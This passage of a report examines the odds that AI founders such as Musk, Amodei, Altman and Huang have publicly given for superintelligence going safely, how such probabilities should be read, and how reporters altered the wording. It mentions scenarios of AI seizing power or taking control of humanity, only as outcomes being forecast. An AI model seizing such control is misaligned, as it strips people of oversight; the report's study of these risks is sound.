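# Founders' stated odds that superintelligence goes safely: what the numbers mean and how they are reached

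## What it means to put a probability on superintelligence going safely

Interviewers often ask the heads of artificial intelligence companies how likely very powerful AI is to turn out well. Some give a percentage, some decline, and some say that any such figure is a guess. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, gave one of the best-known answers on Joe Rogan's podcast on February 28, 2025. Rogan asked whether AI might help with engineering problems such as rocket heat shields, and whether there was "potential for a net benefit". According to the sports news site Sportskeeda, Musk replied that the good outcome was "80% likely" and added, "Only 20% chance of annihilation".

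Musk's 80 percent, which he gave Rogan as an aside, expressed how confident he felt about something that will happen once, if at all. The odds of a car accident can be calculated from many past cases, but there is no record of civilizations building superintelligence from which to calculate how often it goes safely. His figure can still be informative, but a listener who interprets it like accident odds will misunderstand it.

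### Superintelligence, safe transition and p(doom)

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, but speakers differ on how capable it must be. Musk told Rogan to expect something smarter than the smartest human within a year or two, and something smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030, according to the *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* page on Musk Wiki, a fan site that quotes a third-party transcript. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describing systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. Two people can give different odds solely because they define superintelligence differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI at about the human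 level in general, and people in the field usually treat it as the stage before superintelligence.

A safe transition is the arrival of superintelligence without a lasting catastrophe. Most public figures instead give their p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Someone who expected AI to kill nearly everyone but spare a few thousand people could truthfully report a p(doom) close to zero if doom meant extinction.

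The programmer Tim Tyler, a skeptic, seems to have been the first to use the term p(doom), in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason about most things in explicit probabilities. He asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He pointed out that prophets had been wrong about the end of the world for thousands of years, and he suspected that frightening people was good marketing. A year later he used the term again, to warn that an organization raising money to prevent doom was a poor place to ask how likely doom was.

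For more than a decade, "p(doom)" was an inside joke. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers signed an open letter on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, publicly warned about the technology. Reporters began asking people for their p(doom). By 2024 people at San Francisco Bay Area parties were opening conversations with "What's your p(doom)?", and an Australian rock band had named its record label after the term.

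### Frequency, model and degree of belief

The word "probability" has at least three meanings, and the oldest examples are frequencies counted from past cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay against p(doom), uses Graunt's figure as its model of an honest number, because anyone with the same registers could redo the calculation and the next year's deaths would reveal a mistake. A frequency needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be counted together. Graunt's was children born in London. A car insurer might start with all drivers in one city and then narrow the set by age and type of car.

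When there are no past cases to count, a well-tested model can sometimes be used instead. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the energy of an impact relates to how often impacts of that size occur, so they can extend the curve to collisions large enough to cause a global catastrophe, which no one has ever recorded. The estimate is trustworthy because the system is purely physical and the small impacts test the curve. People have tried something similar with AI by assuming that a human-level system needs roughly as many computations as a human brain, estimating that number, and projecting when computers will reach it. These assumptions are much shakier than the asteroid curve. Even if they held, a projection of when such AI could arrive would not tell us whether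 people would keep control of it.

The probability someone puts on superintelligence going safely is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they believe it. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, classifies p(doom) this way. Someone who gives 20 percent does not mean that doom has happened in 20 percent of past cases. Hinton, who has put his own figure at 10 to 20 percent, said on CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling."

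Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, defends using past cases as a reference class even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and look up how often those happen. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. These resemble the development of superintelligence much less than Tetlock's classes resembled a Greek exit. Industrial history, for example, has no episode in which people lost control of something more intelligent than themselves. A forecaster can derive a probability from any of the three classes, but it will mostly reflect which class they chose.

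Calling the figure a belief does not remove the difficulty. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem applies to single events under every interpretation of probability, because a person has to decide what kind of event it is before deciding how likely it is. An essay from Cosmos Institute adds that the rules for degrees of belief require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, so 95 percent and 50 percent are both permissible, and no observation short of the catastrophe can show which is better. That is why the essay takes its title from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a paper too far from evidence to be proved false.

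The objection is sound, and it matters most when governments would restrict people on the basis of such a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of two people who announce an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. A sensible listener would ask for their evidence and ignore the percentage until they gave it. The same response is right for Musk's 80 percent. But dropping the number would not help much. Someone who says "I'm fairly optimistic" instead of "80 percent" has no more evidence, and listeners have to guess whether the speaker thinks the danger is one in five or one in a thousand.

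### What a degree of belief commits a person to

A probability that isn't a count of outcomes can still be defined through betting, as Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. A ticket might pay one dollar if superintelligence arrives and no lasting catastrophe follows, and refund its price if superintelligence never arrives. Someone whose degree of belief in the safe outcome is 80 percent would consider 80 cents a fair price, so they would buy the ticket for less and sell it for more.

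The tickets also show what it means for beliefs to be consistent. Suppose someone gives 80 percent to the safe outcome and 40 percent to the catastrophe. They would then value the two tickets together at $1.20. Only one ticket can pay its $1, so a buyer at that price loses 20 cents if superintelligence arrives, and at best gets the money back if it never does. Musk's 80 and 20 percent pass this test because they add up to 100. He left no room for a middle outcome, telling Rogan that the future would be "either super awesome or super bad." The ticket is only a thought experiment, since nobody would be left to collect after extinction, and real wagers about AI have other problems.

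Two numbers from November 2026 show how much the betting reading captures. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported on a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Their main disagreement was over an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and whether it would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. In terms of tickets, Erdil should be happy to sell at 35 cents and Kokotajlo happy to buy, with each of them expecting to come out about 15 cents ahead or better. To a gambler that is a wide gap. Yet Patel writes that the two men did not think the difference huge, since on either number the world needs a serious plan. Figures that are far apart as bets can be close together as reasons to act.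 (Both numbers concern only the arrival of such AIs. How well the AIs would treat people was a separate point of dispute, and Patel gives no percentage for it.)

A betting price also doesn't show how much the bettor knows. Andrew Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One in three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling one. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the strength of the evidence for a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might all have stars too, so as many as 4/6 of the sides could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the difference between them is ignorance.

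He then applies the same accounting to AI, dividing an opinion about catastrophe into three shares that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 give a probability of 25 percent. So do shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because the first share is still a quarter of the first two combined. A policymaker who hears "25 percent" cannot tell a person who has good reason to think catastrophe unlikely from one who has almost no idea. Lohn proposes also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers would show how easily the probability might change, though anyone forced to act would still have to settle on one.

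### Calibration

Degrees of belief can be checked when there are enough of them. Suppose a weather forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If it rains on about eighty of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If it rains on only sixty, the forecaster was overconfident. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, because an 80 percent forecast allows for one dry day in five. Even ten days show little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see rain on six or fewer of them about one time in eight.

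Calibration describes a person's forecasts as a group, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated. Cosmos Institute makes this point about superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. A superforecaster's 17 percent for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given 17 percent to many other events, and roughly 17 percent of them happened. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known, reward forecasters who do better than that.

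Superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so founders cannot build a track record of predicting how it goes. At most, we can judge their odds by their forecasts on other questions, and nobody knows how well that works. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but lists as an open problem how much that success declines as questions become less traditional. If that is unsettled for forecasters with long public records, a founder's success in building rockets or chatbots is weak evidence for their odds on superintelligence.

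### Founders, and what to ask of their numbers

In this report, a founder is a person who started or runs a company that builds advanced AI or the hardware for it. Founders include Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who started AMI Labs. Axios reports that LeCun considers any guess at p(doom) a wild one. A founder estimate is a probability that a founder states in public about how advanced AI will turn out. Hinton, Christiano and Kokotajlo have all worked at leading AI companies, but they speak as researchers, so this report uses their figures, like those of campaigners, only for comparison.

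To interpret a founder's estimate, a reader needs to know what event it covers, by what date, under what conditions, how the speaker reached it, and who the speaker is. Musk's answer to Rogan leaves the event and the date unclear. He also described an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" as "a miserable outcome". At least some people would still be alive in that world, so it is neither annihilation nor a good outcome, and it is unclear whether it belongs in the 80 or the 20. He dated the arrival of superhuman AI but set no date by which the annihilation would have to happen. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* distinguishes the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200, and the chance of dying shortly after AGI or superintelligence appears.

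Conditions can shift the figure as much as dates do. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and a one-in-five chance of promptly causing disaster if it arrives, can consistently give an 80 percent chance of safety given superintelligence and a p(doom) of 10 percent by 2040. Christiano's number is conditional. Mowshowitz reports it as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. But in the remarks that circulated, Musk put the danger at 20 percent without stating a condition or explaining how he reached the figure. He also owned a company in the AI race. According to Musk Wiki, he recommended its chatbot, Grok, in the same conversation as "aspirationally a maximally truth-seeking AI", and truth-seeking is his remedy for that danger.

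## What founders have said, and in what words

Between July 2023 and September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all spoke publicly about how likely AI is to end in disaster. The table groups fourteen of their remarks by speaker, and nine of them contain a figure. The third column gives the question each speaker was asked, or the topic where reporters did not quote the question. The last column gives the time horizon, the period within which the event must happen to count.

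| Speaker and date | Occasion | Question or topic | Words | Figure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Sept. 2024 | All-In Summit | AI tools and humanoid robots | "human annihilation" | 80% prosperity, 20% annihilation | None |
| Musk, Oct. 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | The future of AI | "10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | 10–20% bad | None |
| Musk, Feb. 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Could AI bring a net benefit? | "Only 20% chance of annihilation" | 80% good, 20% annihilation | None |
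| Musk, March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | How likely are killer robots to annihilate humanity? | "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent" | 10–20% | Five to ten years, in one report |
| Musk, 2025 | X Takeover event | Humans, machines and robots | "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome" | 80–90% good, 10% bad | None |
| Musk, July 2026 | *The Economist* | Is the risk still 10 to 20%? | "It's not zero" | None | Ten years, in the question |
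| Musk, Sept. 2026 | China Media Group, the state broadcaster | What will life be like with a billion robots? | Risk of "being replaced" (from the Chinese) | 90% good, 10% bad | None |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech | Optimist or pessimist? | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | 10–20% | None |
| Amodei, Sept. 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit | What is your p(doom)? | "really, really badly" | 25% bad, 75% good | None |
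| Amodei, Sept. 2026 | CNN | Could AI kill humans, and how probable is it? | "forks into different paths" | None | None |
| Altman, July 2026 | Capitol Hill, to TMZ | What percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity? | "very low" | None | None |
| Altman, Sept. 2026 | *Fortune* | Is there a 10% chance of extinction? | "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" | None | None |
| Huang, Sept. 2026 | CBS News | Warnings about the end of the decade | "0 per cent chance" | 0% | 2030 |
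| Pichai, 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | p(doom) | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | None | None |

### Elon Musk

Half of the remarks are Musk's. At the All-In Summit in September 2024, he gave AI an 80 percent chance of bringing prosperity and a 20 percent chance of "human annihilation", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). The next month, in Riyadh, he was vaguer about both the number and the outcome. He said AI was most likely going to be great, but "There's this sub chance, that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quoted him in *Fortune*'s *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. A columnist in *The Spectator* heard "some chance, which could be", which makes better sense. Musk may well have meant extinction, since he called AI "a significant existential threat"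 in the same interview, but "goes bad" could also describe much milder outcomes.

In February 2025, Musk told Rogan again that the odds were 80 per cent for a good outcome and 20 per cent for "annihilation". In March, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and Musk replied "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", accepting Cruz's choice of event without comment. He then gave the odds of a good outcome, describing a glass "80 to 90 per cent full", with extreme prosperity for everyone.

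Reports of the Cruz interview differ on whether Musk set a deadline. In his *Spectator* column *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, Reilly quotes the answer as continuing, after an ellipsis, "in five to ten years". IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) gives no timeframe for the March 2025 estimate. The ellipsis may replace a second question from Cruz about timing, in which case Musk gave the odds first and the timeframe afterwards. If the timeframe is right, it is the only deadline on any of Musk's figures, and it makes the forecast much more alarming, because a one-in-five chance of annihilation by 2035 is far worse than the same chance at some unspecified time.

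Musk repeated himself at an event called X Takeover, also in 2025: "I think I said I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". He put the chance of a bad outcome at "10%, maybe not awesome situation like Terminator". Both quotes come from PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, a machine transcript that runs the interviewer's next question into the answer, so the exact wording is uncertain. "I think I said" shows that Musk was recalling an earlier line, and nothing in the passage suggests that he had worked out the odds again.

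Musk gave no number when Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed him in July 2026, although several outlets reported that he restated his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. In the transcript on CEOInterviews.AI (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026), she reminded him that he had once put a 10 to 20 percent chance on killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk said that there was still a risk, that "It's not zero", and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he still thought it was 10 to 20 percent, he answered that in the long run we are all dead, and went on to the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets with those odds of dying in an explosion, and he again gave no figure. He did not withdraw the earlier estimate either.

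In that interview, he called an "age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, provided there was no third world war. He also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. So the future he considers likely and good is one in which humans have lost control, which many other people would consider a catastrophe.

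Two months later Musk volunteered a number again. On September 23, 2026, a reporter for China Media Group, the state broadcaster, asked him what daily life would be like in ten years, when he expects there to be a billion humanoid robots. According to the broadcaster's Chinese text, reproduced by 陈 (2026) in *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*, Musk said that he would concentrate on the optimistic prospect, which has a probability of 90 percent, and that people cannot ignore the 10 percent risk of "being replaced" (被替代). The Chinese verb could refer to robots taking people's jobs or to one kind of being superseding another. Musk immediately added that AI safety must be taken seriously, which suggests he meant something worse than unemployment, but the translation is ambiguous.

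Musk described the 90 percent at length but gave the 10 percent only one phrase. He said everyone would have a robot companion like C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars* that could look after elderly parents, mind children and give private lessons. Goods would be so plentiful that money would lose much of its meaning. He had done the same with Cruz, telling him that goods and services would become close to free.

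This is Musk's most recent figure in the table. His interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson aired later, on October 20, but was recorded on August 6, before the Chinese one. According to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, Musk told Isaacson that he could hardly imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence. The article contains no odds.

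Musk's stated chance of a bad outcome fell from 20 percent to 10 over two years. The drop is consistent with growing optimism, as is the mood of the *Economist* interview, but it need not mean that he changed his mind. Ten percent had been the bottom of his range since Riyadh, and he used a different name for the danger almost every time, including annihilation, going bad, killer robots, *Terminator* and being replaced. If being replaced is a different event from annihilation, the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

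When David Faber of CNBC asked Musk what percentage chance he gave AI of destroying humanity, Musk gave no figure. InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI?* reports that he said people call the arrival of artificial general intelligence a singularity because it is "so hard to predict what will happen after that", and called it a double-edged sword. That difficulty is a good reason not to give a number, and it applies equally to the occasions when he did give one.

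### Dario Amodei

Amodei gave his best-known early figure on July 10, 2023, at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm Tech conference. He had just sorted the dangers of AI into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as people misusing models for science and biology, and long-term ones in which systems that can act for themselves become hard to stop. He placed existential risk at the extreme end of the last group. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* then asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic 2023) reports that he guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He did not say what "this" referred to, which could be the loss of control he had just described or all the dangers he had listed.

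At the Axios summit in Washington in September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said, but he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". The quotations are from Axios' *Amodei on AI*.

A reader who puts 2023 beside 2025 will see the danger rise from 10 or 20 percent to 25. That is weak evidence of a change of mind. Kahn had asked about Amodei's temperament and VandeHei about doom. According to Axios, moreover, Amodei had already given 25 percent before the summit, so the higher figure was not news from that day. Like Musk, he also left no room for a middling result. (What exactly the 25 percent covers is a separate difficulty.)

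A year later he stopped giving one overall figure. In an interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper in September 2026, he said he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities", single figures that average over every course events might take, and that he now preferred to talk about which paths lead to good and bad outcomes. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him at length, including the words "instead of saying it's a 10% chance". The 10 percent is an example of the kind of statement he was rejecting, though it could be misread as his own estimate. The closest he came to an overall estimate was saying that there was some chance of things going wrong, but "not all that high", which is hard to reconcile with the one in four he gave the year before.

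### Sam Altman

None of Altman's remarks here contains a percentage of his own. The closest thing to an estimate is an old line quoted in TechRadar by Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman on the dichotomy*. Altman predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that some great companies would come first. The sentence is built like a joke, with the companies as the punch line, so it should not be treated as a forecast, even though "most likely" literally means a p(doom) above 50 percent.

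In July 2026 a reporter from TMZ, the celebrity news site, stopped Sam Altman on Capitol Hill and asked him the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low". TMZ's *Sam Altman on A.I.'s Future Robots Probably Won't Wipe Us Out* reports that he refused to give a number or even a range, and said anyone willing to give one must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. His modesty is reasonable, but "very low" is still a vague estimate.

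Altman was blunter the next month, on a podcast with David Senra released on August 23. He complained that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and job losses without explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harms. He imitated them with the words "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He also said that some people were so nervous about the size of the risks that they felt "a need to protect the world" and wanted to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Altman named nobody, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes the remarks as almost certainly aimed at Amodei. That is the reporter's guess, though a fair one. Altman said he too worried that AI could one day escape human control.

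In September 2026, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off public alarm, Altman gave an interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*. Asked whether there was a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. Whether the figure was 10, eight or six, he said, everyone in the field bore a heavy responsibility. The Reuters report in CNA, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026), makes clear that he was calling any risk of that size intolerable, not choosing among the three figures. Still, his tone had changed since July, when he volunteered that the odds were very low. In September he had the chance to say so again and did not.

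### Jensen Huang and the others

Responding to a widely reported warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, Huang told CBS News that the chance was 0 percent. "However it's characterised, 2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026) reported the remarks.

A probability of exactly zero is an extreme belief. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, people multiply their starting probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who truly held that belief would not revise it even if machines took over. Huang presumably meant that the worry is silly. To his credit, his figure is one of only two in the table with a date, so it can be checked on the first day of 2031. But it only runs through 2030,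 and a person could agree with it and still think catastrophe likely by 2040.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, gave no number. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios, which omits a few words between the two remarks. The remarks can be consistent if he expects people to deal with a danger that would be serious if they ignored it. On that reading, he is describing two probabilities, one before anybody responds and one after. LeCun's view that all such guesses are wild also amounts to a refusal to give a number.

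### What interviewers asked for, and what they got

All nine figures come from live conversation, and all are multiples of five, as one would expect of numbers people give on the spot. Only Huang's figure and, in one report, the one Musk gave Cruz come with a time horizon. Nobody defined the outcome they were putting odds on. Musk's "annihilation" is fairly clear without a definition, but "goes bad", "go wrong" and "really, really badly" are vague.

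Interviewers do not usually get these numbers by asking for them directly. Of the seven who asked outright about the probability of catastrophe (Faber, Cruz, VandeHei, Minton Beddoes, the reporter from TMZ, Shontell and Cooper), only Cruz and VandeHei got a figure. Rogan, Kahn and the Chinese reporter asked about something broader, such as whether AI would bring a net benefit, and each got a percentage. Perhaps founders find it easy to offer a number as a way of saying "probably fine, but take the danger seriously", and harder to defend one when the question is about the number itself.

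Seven cases can't prove that, and the executives may have withheld figures more out of caution than doubt. Four of the five people who got no figure asked in the summer and early autumn of 2026, when a stray percentage from a chief executive could make headlines around the world. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation started the alarm, wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press" to sound sensible.

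### How press reports changed the wording

CEOInterviews.AI's summary of Musk's interview with *The Economist* says he "maintained" that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. The site described the summary as written from the transcript and checked against it, but in the transcript only the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, mentions those numbers. IBTimes UK likewise described Musk as "repeating his earlier estimate". *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, Fong's column in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, credited him with a "stark assessment" that the machines carried a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilating humanity.

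Chinese reports were more careful in the text than in the headings. In *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵 accurately wrote that Musk did not deny the risk, but under a subheading that puts the probability of humanity's end at 10 to 20 percent. 新浪网's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026) has the same sentence about Musk not denying the risk. Its title, which means "AI has a 20% probability of exterminating humanity!", omits the lower end of the range and the fact that the interviewer supplied the number.

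According to 赵's headline, Musk also said he would board a rocket with a 20 percent chance of exploding, and enjoy the ride. The CEOInterviews.AI transcript doesn't firmly support that. It attributes the reply "Yes, but you can't do anything about it" to Musk, but then attributes to the interviewer a long speech about having founded OpenAI, which can only be Musk's. Because the speakers are mixed up at that point, either of them could have said "yes", and only the recording can settle which.

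Reporters who repeat a founder's odds most often change the event. Amodei said "really, really badly", and Axios told its readers the question was about the probability that AI "destroys humanity". That gloss is natural, because VandeHei had asked for a p(doom), but Amodei had objected to the term and chosen other words. A single article in IBTimes UK uses "annihilation", "extinction risk", "catastrophe" and "a severe outcome" for the event behind one of Musk's estimates. This is partly excusable, because Musk has said "annihilation" more than once, but when he speaks only of AI going bad, an exact report would say no more than that. A Russian report, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), instead softened the event behind the 90 and 10 percent from his Chinese interview, calling the risk of being replaced a "negative scenario".

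News reports also drop or add dates. Huang ruled out the end of the world in 2030, but the Business Times report, which came from Bloomberg, opened with him saying that the technology poses no extinction risk to humanity, a much broader claim. IBTimes Australia added a date to Amodei's CNN interview. The headline of its report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper*, goes on to describe his fear of a threat to humanity "This Decade". The end of the decade was Coxon's phrase. Amodei had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he gave no date in the remarks the article quotes.

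Founders' odds can look comparable when they are quoted without the original wording. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) introduced her interview with Altman by giving Musk's p(doom) as between 10 and 20 percent and Amodei's as "slightly higher at 10% to 25%". Amodei's 10% is the low end of his 2023 answer about being an optimist or a pessimist, and the 25% is the figure he gave in 2025, when VandeHei asked him about doom.

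## Which event the number covers

The founders' figures would be hard to compare even with identical questions and accurate reporting, because "AI goes safely" can describe several different events. Some people mean only that humanity survives. Others mean that people stay in charge, that nothing terrible happens, or that life gets much better. Switching between these meanings can change a speaker's figure by tens of percentage points, even if their beliefs about AI stay the same.

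For example, an invented forecaster, Ana, assumes that superintelligence arrives and divides what could follow into five outcomes. Her numbers are also invented.

| Outcome | Ana's probability | Chance of "safe" if this row and those above it count as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4% | 96% |
| Permanent loss of human control, without extinction | 8% | 88% |
| Catastrophe caused by people using AI | 8% | 80% |
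| Mixed outcome | 20% | 60% |
| Flourishing | 60% | – |

The mixed outcome might be a world in which doctors can cure most diseases but many people have permanently lost their jobs. The rows can overlap because some describe a result and one describes a cause. Axios sorts the dangers only by cause, into people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, and either could end in extinction. To handle overlaps, Ana puts each future in the highest row that fits, so if terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count as extinction.

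The odds Ana gives a reporter depend on which outcome the reporter asks about. She puts the chance that humanity survives at 96 percent, that people survive and keep control of their future at 88 percent, that they avoid a lasting catastrophe of any kind at 80 percent, and that they flourish at 60 percent.

Ana's answers span 36 points, while the figures that heads of AI companies have put on the danger span 25, from Huang's 0 percent to Amodei's 25 percent. This comparison depends partly on the numbers chosen for Ana. The mixed outcome accounts for 20 of her 36 points, so the span would be smaller for someone who thought that outcome unlikely. But even if she counts the mixed outcome as safe, her chance of a bad outcome is 4 percent or 20 percent, depending on what she calls bad.

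### Why 80 and 20 leave no room for the middle

Ana's 80 percent is the same figure Musk gave Rogan, but she puts extinction at 4 percent, while he put annihilation at 20. Her other 16 points of danger cover futures in which some people are still alive. Musk's two numbers add up to 100, so if he meant them literally, he gave no probability to a dictatorship that rules through AI, a pandemic that kills a billion people and then ends, or a world in which some things get much better and others much worse.

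One argument for leaving out outcomes between flourishing and extinction is that a system far more capable than people would probably get whatever it wanted. People would do extremely well if it cared about them and might not survive if it didn't. The argument assumes that a single system, or several with the same aims, decides everything. It also conflicts with futures Musk has described. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023, he said there was a small likelihood of AI annihilating humanity. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says it's not impossible for AI to control humanity* (2023), he mentioned as a separate possibility that AI might take control for people's own safety and become a sort of "uber-nanny". He described much the same future to Rogan as a "woke nanny AI".

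Musk's 20 percent probably covers more than annihilation. He may have used "annihilation" to mean bad outcomes in general, or he may have ignored everything between the extremes. If he meant bad outcomes in general, he was much less worried about extinction than he sounded.

### What belongs in Amodei's 25 percent

The event Musk named is probably narrower than what he meant. Amodei's phrase, "really, really badly", could cover almost any bad outcome, and journalists have interpreted it differently. Axios wrote of AI destroying humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) describes a "society-ending disaster", badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attaches the figure to job losses and security risks, but the line beneath it lists job losses, national security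 risks and a 25 percent chance of disaster as separate warnings. None of the three articles quotes Amodei explaining what the 25 percent includes.

His other statements suggest that he did not count job losses alone as things going really, really badly. Axios recalled that he had already warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In June 2026 he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that there would be "a hell of a lot of disruption", though he expected the economy to adjust, according to the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If widespread layoffs were enough to count as a bad outcome, he would have had to give odds well above 25 percent. His 75 percent for things going "really, really well" therefore probably includes a good deal of at least temporary unemployment, along with the century's worth of medical and scientific progress he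 described to Chang. A jobs crisis that never ended, or that brought down governments, could still fall within the 25 percent.

An essay Amodei published in January 2026 better shows what he considers a disaster. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarizes the dangers it describes as AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals creating biological weapons. Ana would count the first as loss of control, unless it killed everyone, and the other two as catastrophes caused by people. If Amodei's 25 percent covers all three, it corresponds to Ana's 20 percent, and his estimate for extinction could be far lower.

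CEOInterviews.AI's summary of the Bloomberg interview uses yet another name for the event, giving Amodei's odds of "civilizational collapse" as 10 to 25 percent. The site also attributed to Musk a figure that only his interviewer had spoken, so "collapse" may have been Chang's word. If Amodei did accept it, his estimate covered more than extinction but not all the dangers in his essay, since a stable dictatorship would not be a collapse.

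When the event is vague, the person who gives the lower number may be the more worried about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's odds as 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's as 25 percent, but it describes Hinton's figure as the chance of human extinction and repeats Amodei's own vaguer words for his. Ana gives 20 percent to catastrophe but only 4 percent to extinction. If Amodei's odds divide in a similar way, he would put extinction at about 5 percent, and Hinton's figure would be two to four times as high.

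### Whether losing control counts as safe

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is a bad outcome, but there is less agreement about a future in which machines run the world and treat people well.

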